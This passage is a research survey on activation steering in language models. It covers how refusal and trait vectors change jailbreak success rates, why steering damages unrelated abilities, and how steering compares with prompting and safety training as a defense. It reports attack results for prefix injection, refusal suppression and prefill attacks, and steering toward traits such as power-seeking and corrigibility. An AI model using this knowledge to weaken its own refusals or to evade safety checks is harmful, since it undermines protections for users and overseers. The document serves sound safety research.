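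Including the refused harmful requests made little difference. Difference in means lowered Llama 3.1's jailbreak resistance by 28 points with or without them. Surgical did somewhat better than the other methods, with MMLU losses of at most 2 points, but it still lowered jailbreak resistance by 9 to 25 points. Its built-in safeguard doesn't seem to cover disguised harmful requests.

Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on where the prompts lie in activation space. A jailbreak moves the activation of a harmful request toward those of harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses any prompt whose component along the refusal direction is above 0. A plain harmful request has a component of 6, a harmless request that sounds dangerous has 2, and a jailbreak has 1. Steering that lowers every component by 3 leaves them at 3, −1 and −2. The model still refuses the plain harmful request and now answers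 the harmless one, as intended, but it also answers the jailbreak.

This explanation fits methods that make the same change on every prompt. A method that can distinguish jailbreaks from harmless requests along another direction does not have to make this trade-off. AdaSteer, which was tuned on a few jailbreaks, improved on both measures in Llama and Gemma. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

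The trained vector caused the worst loss of capability in Qwen, whose MMLU score fell from 62% to 33%, not far above chance. Its GSM8K score fell from 19% to 2%. A likely cause is the steering strength. The vector is trained for a strength of 1, but the search on the validation set led to a strength of 3 for Qwen, compared with 0.5 for both Llama models. With a version of the vector trained without the refused harmful requests, Qwen lost only 3 points on MMLU.

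For the other 19 combinations, Goyal and Daumé found no significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K. But each test had only 500 questions, so even sizable losses could fall short of significance. Llama 3.1 lost 7 points on MMLU with difference in means and 8 with the trained vector, and neither loss was significant.

The same pattern appeared when they steered models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory. With difference in means, Qwen gave the answer in the text 80% of the time, up from 55%. Without any text, its accuracy hardly changed, going from 42% to 40%. But when the text was irrelevant, accuracy fell from 25% to 4%. For example, the question might ask who won the 1994 college basketball championship, while the text was about the 1996 winner. Steering made the model rely more on whatever text it received, including text that didn't answer the question.

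### Vectors for traits unrelated to refusal

Steering toward an aim with no obvious connection to refusal can also affect how well jailbreaks work. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, hallucination, openness and a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They computed the vectors from contrasting multiple-choice answers, as Panickssery and colleagues had done, and added them at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The six models were Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests, either plain or combined with one of two simple attacks, prefix injection and refusal suppression.

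Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The rate usually changed by less than 15 points for plain requests and often by more than 30 for requests with an attack. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen answered only 4% of the harmful requests. Steering with a self-awareness vector, which makes the model more likely to describe itself as an AI text model, raised that share to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%.

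Some results would surprise a safety team. Steering toward sycophancy, openness or self-awareness generally made jailbreaks more successful, while steering toward anti-LGBTQ views or coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. Reversing the vector's sign roughly reversed the effect. Steering against sycophancy should therefore also help against jailbreaks, but steering against prejudice or such coordination, both reasonable safety aims, should make a model easier to jailbreak.

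Li and colleagues measured capability for three of the nine traits, using MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. They report that accuracy typically moved by less than 5 points, but some changes were much larger. Llama 2's MMLU score fell in all six steered settings, by 3.6 to 8.5 points. Qwen 7B's MMLU score ranged from 3 points below its unsteered score to 12 points above it.

Several of the unchanged scores are also poor evidence that steering preserved capability. Gemma scored 22.0% on MMLU in every setting, below chance, probably because its answers weren't registered correctly. All four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA scores, to the first decimal place, with and without steering. Since the same vectors greatly changed how these models handled harmful requests, steering likely failed to take effect in the TriviaQA runs.

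### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the changes in attack success to overlap with the refusal direction. A vector that points partly away from refusal weakens it, whatever trait the vector is for. To test this, they computed the cosine similarity between each trait vector v and the refusal direction r, and fitted a straight line for each model:

change in attack success rate per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ × cos(v, r)

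With the prefix injection attack, this line explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models. The sixth, the smallest Qwen, showed no relationship under this attack but did under the other two conditions. In the largest Qwen, γ₁ was −193, so a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction would raise the attack success rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to it. In Llama 2, the difference would be less than 4 points. Each line was fitted to only nine vectors.

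Overlap also predicted over-refusal in the Qwen models. The anti-LGBTQ vector, which points partly toward refusal, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector reduced them.

Because γ₁ grows with model size, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Vector length may explain part of this growth. The push along the refusal direction equals the steering strength times the length of v times the cosine, but the fitted line leaves out the length. If the vectors are longer in larger models, the line will be steeper even if the models are equally sensitive.

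A stronger test is to remove the overlap and see whether the effect disappears. Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, as Surgical does to clean its direction. This reduced the average change in attack success by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. So the overlap causes part of the effect, but most of the effect remains without it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, of which r is only one, and that later layers may recreate the removed component.

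*Steering Externalities* found that vectors learned for harmless aims can weaken refusal, and *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even random vectors can. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction, which is another reason to doubt that overlap with a single refusal direction fully explains the weakening.

Removing a better-chosen direction from the steering vector may still restore most of the lost safety. A 2026 workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) uses optimization to find the direction whose removal best restores safety. The corrected vectors kept their original effect and weakened safety much less, including against types of attack not used in the optimization. False refusals changed little.

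## Why does one direction disturb unrelated abilities, and can the damage be predicted?

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The steering direction may overlap with features that other abilities use, a large push may move activations outside the range that later layers can process, or the push may draw attention away from tokens the model needs. Each explanation has some experimental support, but the experiments involve different behaviors and steering methods, and none of the experiments establishes which cause matters most when steering along a refusal direction makes a model worse at math.

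Side effects on other behaviors are partly predictable. A 2026 method that needs only unsteered text correctly predicts whether steering will strengthen or weaken another behavior in about seven in ten of the cases with the largest predicted effects. It predicts changes in behaviors such as thoroughness, but not losses on tests such as GSM8K.

### Features that share dimensions

Language models seem to represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features therefore can't all be at right angles to one another, so changing one also changes others, as *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains.

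If three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, adding 2 along one of them lowers the components along the other two by 1 each. In a real model the overlaps are much smaller, but there are many more of them. If n features point in random directions in d dimensions, adding a vector of length c along one of them changes the component along each of the others by about c/√d. With d = 4,096 and c = 10, each change is about 0.16, but across 32,768 features the squares of these changes add up to about nc²/d = 800, eight times the square of the intended change. The damage depends on how well later layers suppress small disturbances.

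Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure this disturbance. With Δh for the change that steering makes to an activation, they define collateral damage as

average of (f · Δh)² over all other feature directions f

Nobody can list every feature, so the researchers estimate this quantity from ordinary activations as ΔhᵀΣΔh, where Σ is the average of hhᵀ. In Qwen2.5-14B, collateral damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. However, the data points come from steering at different strengths, and a stronger push both disturbs other features more and takes activations farther from their usual range. The correlation therefore fits either explanation, overlap with other features or activations leaving their usual range.

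*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that behaviors share dimensions. The researchers represented each of five categories of refusal, including refusals over copyright, sexual content and deception, by a plane in activation space and removed one plane at a time. In Llama 3 8B, removing a category's plane shifted the log-odds of refusing by about 4.1 for that category and by 3.7, on average, for the other four.

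The overlap between two planes did not reliably predict the size of the effect. Large effects occurred mainly when the planes overlapped and the removed plane also lay close to the directions most strongly tied to whether the model refuses or complies. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the deception plane strongly affected the sexual content category, but removing the sexual content plane had little effect on the deception category.

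Removing random planes had 147 to 319 times less effect, but a large gap is unsurprising. A random plane in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically holds about 0.05% of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. All five categories end in the same decision to refuse, so the results better explain why steering for one safety aim disturbs another than why it causes wrong answers in arithmetic.

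Some overlap comes from the examples used to compute the direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that when data is limited, the direction can include factors that happen to occur alongside the behavior. Better examples could remove this overlap, but not the overlap that comes from having too few dimensions.

### Activations outside their usual range

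During training, later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers ordinarily produce, and these probably fill only a small part of activation space. A large enough push along the steering direction moves an activation outside that part, to values the later layers were not trained to process.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this idea into a formula. For each question they prepared two answers, one that shows the target behavior and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers, so it should fall when the model starts to write nonsense. With λ for the steering strength, the model is

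preference = (αλ + β) × D(λ) + b

utility = β′ × D(λ) + b′

D(λ) = (1 + (λ − λ₀)² / L)^(−p)

D is the validity of the activation, which is 1 in the activation's usual range and falls toward 0 outside it. α measures how directly the steering direction points toward the behavior, and β reflects the model's initial preference. L sets how far steering can go before validity drops, p sets how steeply it drops, and λ₀ is the steering strength at which validity is highest, usually near zero. Xu and colleagues fit D separately for preference and utility, and for positive and negative strengths.

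The numbers in this table are illustrative and are calculated with α = 1, β′ = 3, L = 16, p = 1 and everything else set to zero.

| Strength λ | Validity D | Preference (log-odds) | Utility (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Preference first rises almost in proportion to steering strength. The first two units of strength raise preference by 1.6 and lower utility by 0.6, while the next two raise preference by only 0.4 and lower utility by 0.9. Beyond a strength of 4, both fall. Bas and Novak saw the same rise and fall in Llama 3.1. With p = ½, preference would level off instead of falling.

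Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions about psychopathic traits, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. The curves fitted about equally well when the researchers made small changes to the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

The close fit is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears. The preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, enough to fit almost any smooth rise and fall. The fit also uses only the steering strength and the answer probabilities, so it doesn't test whether validity falls because activations have left their usual range. Utility can also drop when steering makes a third, equally good answer more likely. Xu and colleagues did little testing on safety-critical content.

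Abrupt collapses are perhaps better evidence, since we would expect a sudden drop when activations cross a boundary. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, slightly increasing the clamp on a refusal feature reduced Llama 3.1's GSM8K score to nearly zero. However, MMLU fell more gradually, and overlap could also cause a sudden drop if later layers are robust to small disturbances but not larger ones.

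The boundary, if there is one, differs between models. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) tested steering against sycophancy. Mistral 7B wrote mostly normal text at strengths up to 2.5 and collapsed into repetition or near-empty answers at 6. Llama 3.1 8B was borderline at 6 and had collapsed by 20.

Shrinking a steered activation back to its original length isn't enough to return it to the usual range, because it can still point in an unusual direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared two methods that both preserve length, and at high strengths one of them made next-token predictions much worse and lost more accuracy on MMLU.

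The range explanation also suggests why methods with a threshold do less damage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues that activation capping keeps activations closer to their usual distribution because it acts only on those that have drifted. This fits the large MMLU loss that Herbster and colleagues found when one of their threshold methods pushed neutral tokens too far. But smaller and rarer pushes would also disturb fewer overlapping features, so these results don't show which explanation is right. The damage from the philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini doesn't show this either, since a strong push along any feature could move activations out of their usual range or disturb overlapping features.

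### Attention drawn to the wrong tokens

In the attention step, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors computed from its activation. The model compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token up to that point, and converts the resulting scores into shares of attention:

score = q · k / √d

share = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over all these tokens

The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. Adding λr to the query changes each score by λ(r · k)/√d. Changing every score by the same amount leaves the shares the same, so the shares change only if r · k differs between keys.

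Suppose the model needs one number from a math problem. The number's token has an attention score of 4, and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. The number receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 20), or 73%, of the attention. If steering raises the other 20 scores by 1, the number's share falls to 50%.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering the queries often moves attention in this way. On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Luo and colleagues call these focus tokens and the rest tail tokens. Stronger steering moved more attention from focus tokens to tail tokens.

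Protecting every attention share would prevent the damage but also the steering, because a vector added to the queries can act only by changing those shares. Even a partial version of this fix, which removed the directions behind just 20% of the variation in keys, largely eliminated the steering effect. Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), therefore blocks only shifts from focus tokens to tail tokens:

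1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and identify the focus and tail tokens for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention step.
2. Subtract the keys of tail tokens from those of focus tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the total squared length of these differences.
3. In the 20% of heads where steering would shift attention most, remove the steering vector's components along those directions.
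4. Add the corrected vectors to the queries in these heads, and the original vectors in all the others.

The tests steered Llama 3.1 8B toward power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness. None of these is refusal. Nobody would want the first two in a product, so they mainly test control over the model. In the table, a judge model scores the first three behaviors from 1 to 4, and the other figures are percentages. IFBench tests instruction following.

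| Measure | Unsteered | Plain query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| IFBench | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept over 95% of the steering effect and held the average loss on the four capability tests to about 7%, compared with 55% for plain query steering. The loss was larger in mathematics, where SKOP lowered the score by 8.6 points, or 11% of the original. Plain steering's loss was so large partly because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best, regardless of capability, but SKOP kept its advantage at other strengths.

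The errors also look like errors of attention. On one GSM8K problem, the model with plain steering wrongly answered that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza. With SKOP, it solved the problem. In another test, the model retrieved facts hidden in long texts while being steered to put its answers in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with plain query steering and 88% with SKOP.

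This is good evidence that lost attention causes the damage when steering acts on queries. It is weaker evidence about ordinary refusal steering, which changes the residual stream and therefore also alters keys, values and the MLP steps. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that attention scores matter surprisingly little for refusal. They added a refusal vector to three small models, which then answered at most 3% of 100 harmless requests. When they held every attention score at its unsteered level, the models still answered only 3% to 14%. When they held the value vectors at their unsteered state, the models answered 49% to 99%.

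In experiments that steered toward and away from refusal, freezing the attention scores weakened steering by 8.83% on average, while freezing the values weakened it by 64%. So a refusal vector works mostly by changing what attention passes on, and very little by changing which tokens it selects. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure capability. The same vector could draw attention away from the numbers in a math problem even if that shift contributes nothing to refusal.

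### Forecasting changes in other behaviors

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has the broadest measurements of side effects. It covers 67 behaviors, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters generated about 128,000 steered answers per model and had a judge model score each answer from 1 to 4 on every behavior.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only 9. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse.

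These results support the overlap explanation. The experimenters kept the steering strength below the point where text degenerates, and random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. If leaving the usual range were the main cause of the damage, random directions should have changed the scores more.

But side effects do not depend only on how much two directions overlap. If they did, steering A would affect B in the same way that steering B affects A. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

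Steering toward one behavior can increase a second behavior even when steering toward the second decreases the first. This can happen if the direction that produces a behavior differs from the direction along which later layers detect it. Suppose the steering directions for thoroughness and disclosure are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their detection directions are (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness changes disclosure by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, while steering toward disclosure changes thoroughness by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The cosine similarity between the steering directions is 0.6 in either order, so it cannot predict this difference.

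Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal either. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' results, but the newer study tested about 50 steering directions per model, compared with their nine, and used a much wider range of prompts. A low similarity to the refusal direction doesn't prove that a vector is safe.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses the difference between steering and detection to make its forecasts:

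1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers, and record the activations at the steered layer and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. For each behavior, train a linear probe r that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. For a steering direction v, compute r · (Wv). A positive result means that steering should strengthen the behavior, and a negative result means that it should weaken it.

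The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of steering directions they had not seen before, measured by rank correlation.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes applied after actually steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Repeated measurement of side effects | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

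The forecast is more accurate than similarity in all three models, but far less accurate than the reliability of the measurements would allow. Actually steering the model and then applying the probes is only slightly more accurate, so most of the error comes from the probes rather than W.

Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method is less useful for predicting size. Averaging the effects that other steering directions have on a behavior identifies the largest side effects more accurately, but it requires measuring those effects first.

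The test includes only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect reliably. The judge's scores are also uncertain, because human raters reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviors. Even among the largest predicted effects, about one in four has the wrong sign, so the forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first but can't replace the tests.

### Choosing SAE features that steer cleanly

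The two refusal features that O'Brien and colleagues clamped in Phi-3 Mini damaged its mathematical ability by very different amounts. A developer would like to predict such differences before steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to do this for 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

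Duan defines a clean feature by two measures. Stability is how consistently steering changes next-token scores across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. The predictors come from the SAE and from unsteered text. One is crowding, the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's vector and its nearest neighbors. Another is the direct output effect, or how much the vector would change next-token scores if it skipped the remaining layers.

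Combining the predictors gave correlations between 0.38 and 0.63 with the number of later features disturbed. In GPT-2 small, crowding was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.47, as one would expect from the overlap explanation. In Pythia and Llama, the best was the direct output effect, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46.

Duan then used the predictions to pick features and tested them on new text. In Llama, features that looked clean disturbed 26% fewer later features per unit of effect than those that looked messy, but they weren't significantly more stable. Both measures improved in GPT-2 small, only stability clearly improved in Pythia, and collateral spread fell by just 4% in Gemma. With an SAE four times as wide for Llama, the predictions still worked, but using them to select features helped less reliably.

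A developer would therefore have to refit the predictors for each model and SAE. Duan also steered only the last token, mostly at a strength of 1, so the results provide little evidence about the strong clamps that ruin performance in mathematics. The number of disturbed features also doesn't measure the loss of accuracy. A more useful test for safety steering would be to apply the predictors to a set of refusal features and compare the predictions with GSM8K scores.

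### Experiments that would separate the explanations

For refusal steering, the attention explanation is the easiest to test. Cheng and colleagues have a method that freezes attention scores while a refusal vector acts on everything else, so someone could run GSM8K under the same conditions. If accuracy recovers and the model still refuses harmful requests, shifts in attention caused the loss. Freezing the scores would then be a practical fix, although it requires an unsteered pass alongside each steered one. If accuracy stays low, the damage comes from overlap or from activations outside their usual range.

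Researchers could separate those two explanations by comparing pushes of equal length along directions where ordinary activations vary a lot and directions where they vary little. Suppose activations average zero along two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. A push of 5 is half a standard deviation along the first and five standard deviations along the second, so the range explanation predicts more damage along the second. The collateral damage formula predicts more damage along the first, with 5² × 10² = 2,500 compared with 5² × 1² = 25 along the second.

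Another useful test would run GSM8K with the random control directions from *How Far Can You Steer?*, which have the same length as the real directions. If they lower accuracy as much as the refusal direction does, the size of the push matters more than which features the direction overlaps with.

Another option is to keep activations within their usual range while steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the usual method, steering in a straight line, with steering along a curved path fitted to the activations the model normally produces. If both methods raised refusal of harmful requests by the same amount but only straight-line steering lowered GSM8K scores, that would suggest the damage comes from pushing activations outside their usual range.

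## Is steering better than a system prompt or further training?

Steering is usually not better than a system prompt or further training when it replaces them. A system prompt tends to produce the wanted behavior with less damage to the model's other abilities than steering does, as long as nobody is trying to override the prompt. In an experiment that tried all three methods against jailbreaks, a small amount of safety training gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness. Steering is more promising as an addition, because it weakened one attack that system prompts barely affected, and combining it with a prompt can work better than using either alone.

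### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts, such as code that contains syntax errors. The task was to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work each concept into their answers to ordinary requests. The steering methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. For prompting, the researchers put an instruction written by another language model before the user's request.

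A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't make up for broken text by mentioning the concept more often.

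Prompting won clearly, and fine-tuning came second. A year later, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, narrowly overtook prompting with a method that copies it. They ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the activations. The difference, which is what the instruction contributes, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. Their method instead learns the strength from the activation:

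h′ = h + λ · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the direction, and training sets z, w and b so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. The A-PSR version does this at every layer. The table gives AxBench scores, and the single-layer methods in it steer at layer 20.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations at several layers) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
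| LoRA (a small trained addition to the weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (a probe combined with a trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Difference in means scored less than a third as high as prompting at steering, but it was excellent at detecting concepts. Given one passage with the concept and one without, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a prompted judge model. This is another reason to think that much of the benefit of conditional steering comes from the detector.

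Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench understated how well SAEs can steer. When they selected and labeled the features with a supervised procedure, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA. This was a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting.

### Eleven side effects in one number

AxBench doesn't measure whether a steered model can still answer history questions or resist jailbreaks. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a broader test with 15 metrics: one for how clearly the concept appears, 11 for side effects, and three for how well a method works in other languages and with less or different training data. They tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt.

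The 11 side-effect metrics are relevance, fluency, MMLU, MATH, IFEval, TruthfulQA, a set of language-understanding tasks, two measures of social bias, attack success rate and over-refusal. To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each change by the range of its scale:

loss = (unsteered score − steered score) / range

They reverse the sign where a lower score is better, then average the 11 losses with equal weight. Suppose relevance falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale, MATH accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, the attack success rate falls from 10% to 2%, and nothing else changes. The losses are 0.20, 0.10 and −0.08, and the combined side effect is 0.22 / 11 = 0.02. The average can therefore be small even when the loss in mathematics is serious.

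On both models, any activation method that achieved more of the target behavior than prompting also had a greater combined side effect. A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model. Its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the 11 metrics worsened on average by 11% and 12% of their range.

This result doesn't seem to depend on weighting the metrics equally. Yang and colleagues recalculated the scores with a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no competing method beat the prompt on both counts. With weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model, so a developer who cares about only one or two abilities might find something better than prompting. Prompting also isn't necessarily the best choice for a developer who would accept more side effects to get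 more of the behavior.

Yang and colleagues' figures for English requests, which cover 50 concepts, show this choice. All are changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt that demands the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
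| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

A-PSR had a larger effect than the written prompt in both models, but it also reduced relevance more. In the 9B model, the blunt fixed prompt had a slightly larger effect than A-PSR and reduced relevance even more.

These results provide little direct evidence about safety. Yang and colleagues drew the 500 concepts from labels for SAE features, which Wu and colleagues describe as skewed toward particular words. Working an unrelated subject into an answer makes the answer less relevant almost by definition, whereas steering toward refusal does harm in other ways. Jailbreaks appear only as a side effect, and no user tries to talk the model out of the concept. The tests are good evidence of how much steering harms performance in general, but they can't show whether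 prompting or steering makes a model refuse harmful requests more often.

### Learned interventions, little data and other languages

Methods that learn from the model's output usually did better than directions computed from averages. On the English requests, A-PSR improved the 9B model's overall AxBench score by 1.18, compared with 0.35 for difference in means and about 0.1 for two versions of PCA. Yang and colleagues suggest that averages contain no feedback about how the model will behave once steered. But one learned method, a plain trained vector, improved the score by only 0.06.

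The better methods also need more data. Difference in means had a small effect overall, but reached a large share of it with a few examples. So did HyperSteer, which uses a pretrained network to generate a vector from a description of the concept. A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples to approach their full effect. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, A-PSR improved the 9B model's score by 0.91 and LoRA by 0.09. Prompting, which needs no examples, improved it by 1.06.

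Yang and colleagues then gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish without changing the steering strength. The concept usually appeared about as often as it did in English, but the answers lost more relevance and fluency. Prompting kept 100% of its overall gain in the 2B model and 95% in the 9B model, while A-PSR kept 92% and 96%. Difference in means kept only 46% in the 2B model.

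### Feature steering on exam questions

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured lost knowledge more directly. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that finds SAE features matching a plain-language request and sets their values. They asked two Llama models to reason through 171 MMLU questions in 14 styles, such as "funny", "concise and direct" or "misleading and ambiguous". A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it showed the style.

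| Measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, accuracy (%) | 64.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 8B, style | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |
| Llama 70B, style | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The loss depended heavily on the style. The 8B model answered 61% of questions correctly when steered to be concise, but only 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when steered to be educational. Some of these errors may be formatting errors, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer without the required tag as wrong.

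They conclude that simple prompting gives the best balance. In the 70B model, though, the prompt raised the style rating by only 0.02, so it preserved accuracy while barely changing the style. A fairer comparison would use a more forceful prompt and weaker steering, but the experiment tested steering only at Auto Steer's default strength. The 14 styles do not include refusal or honesty.

### A direct comparison on jailbreaks

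Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, compared steering, prompting and training as defenses for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They also introduced KL-then-steer (KTS), which trains a model to tolerate steering before anyone steers it. The steps are:

1. Compute many steering vectors by contrasting sentences about subjects such as crime with sentences about harmless ones such as tennis.
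2. Give the model ordinary questions while adding a random one of these vectors at a random strength.
3. Train a LoRA addition to minimize the KL divergence between the steered model's next-token probabilities and those of the original, unsteered model. In some batches, leave out the vector.
4. Steer the trained model with a harmlessness vector.

Stickland and colleagues found that the vector still worked on jailbreaks after this kind of training, even though the training teaches the model to ignore the vector. They attribute this to jailbreaks looking unlike the ordinary questions used in training.

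The table gives success rates for ten ordinary jailbreak formats, tested together with some plain requests, and for a stronger attack called prefill. MT-Bench rates helpfulness in conversation out of 10. The safety training adds a LoRA adapter that makes the model prefer harmless answers to harmful ones.

| Setting | Ordinary jailbreaks (%) | Prefill (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
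| Steered, strength 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Steered, strength 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| Cautious system prompt, version 1 | 11.6 | 90 | 3.54 |
| Cautious system prompt, version 2 | 15.2 | 88 | 4.44 |
| Safety training | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| KTS, steered at 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| KTS, steered at 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |
| KTS and safety training, steered at 0.125 | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |

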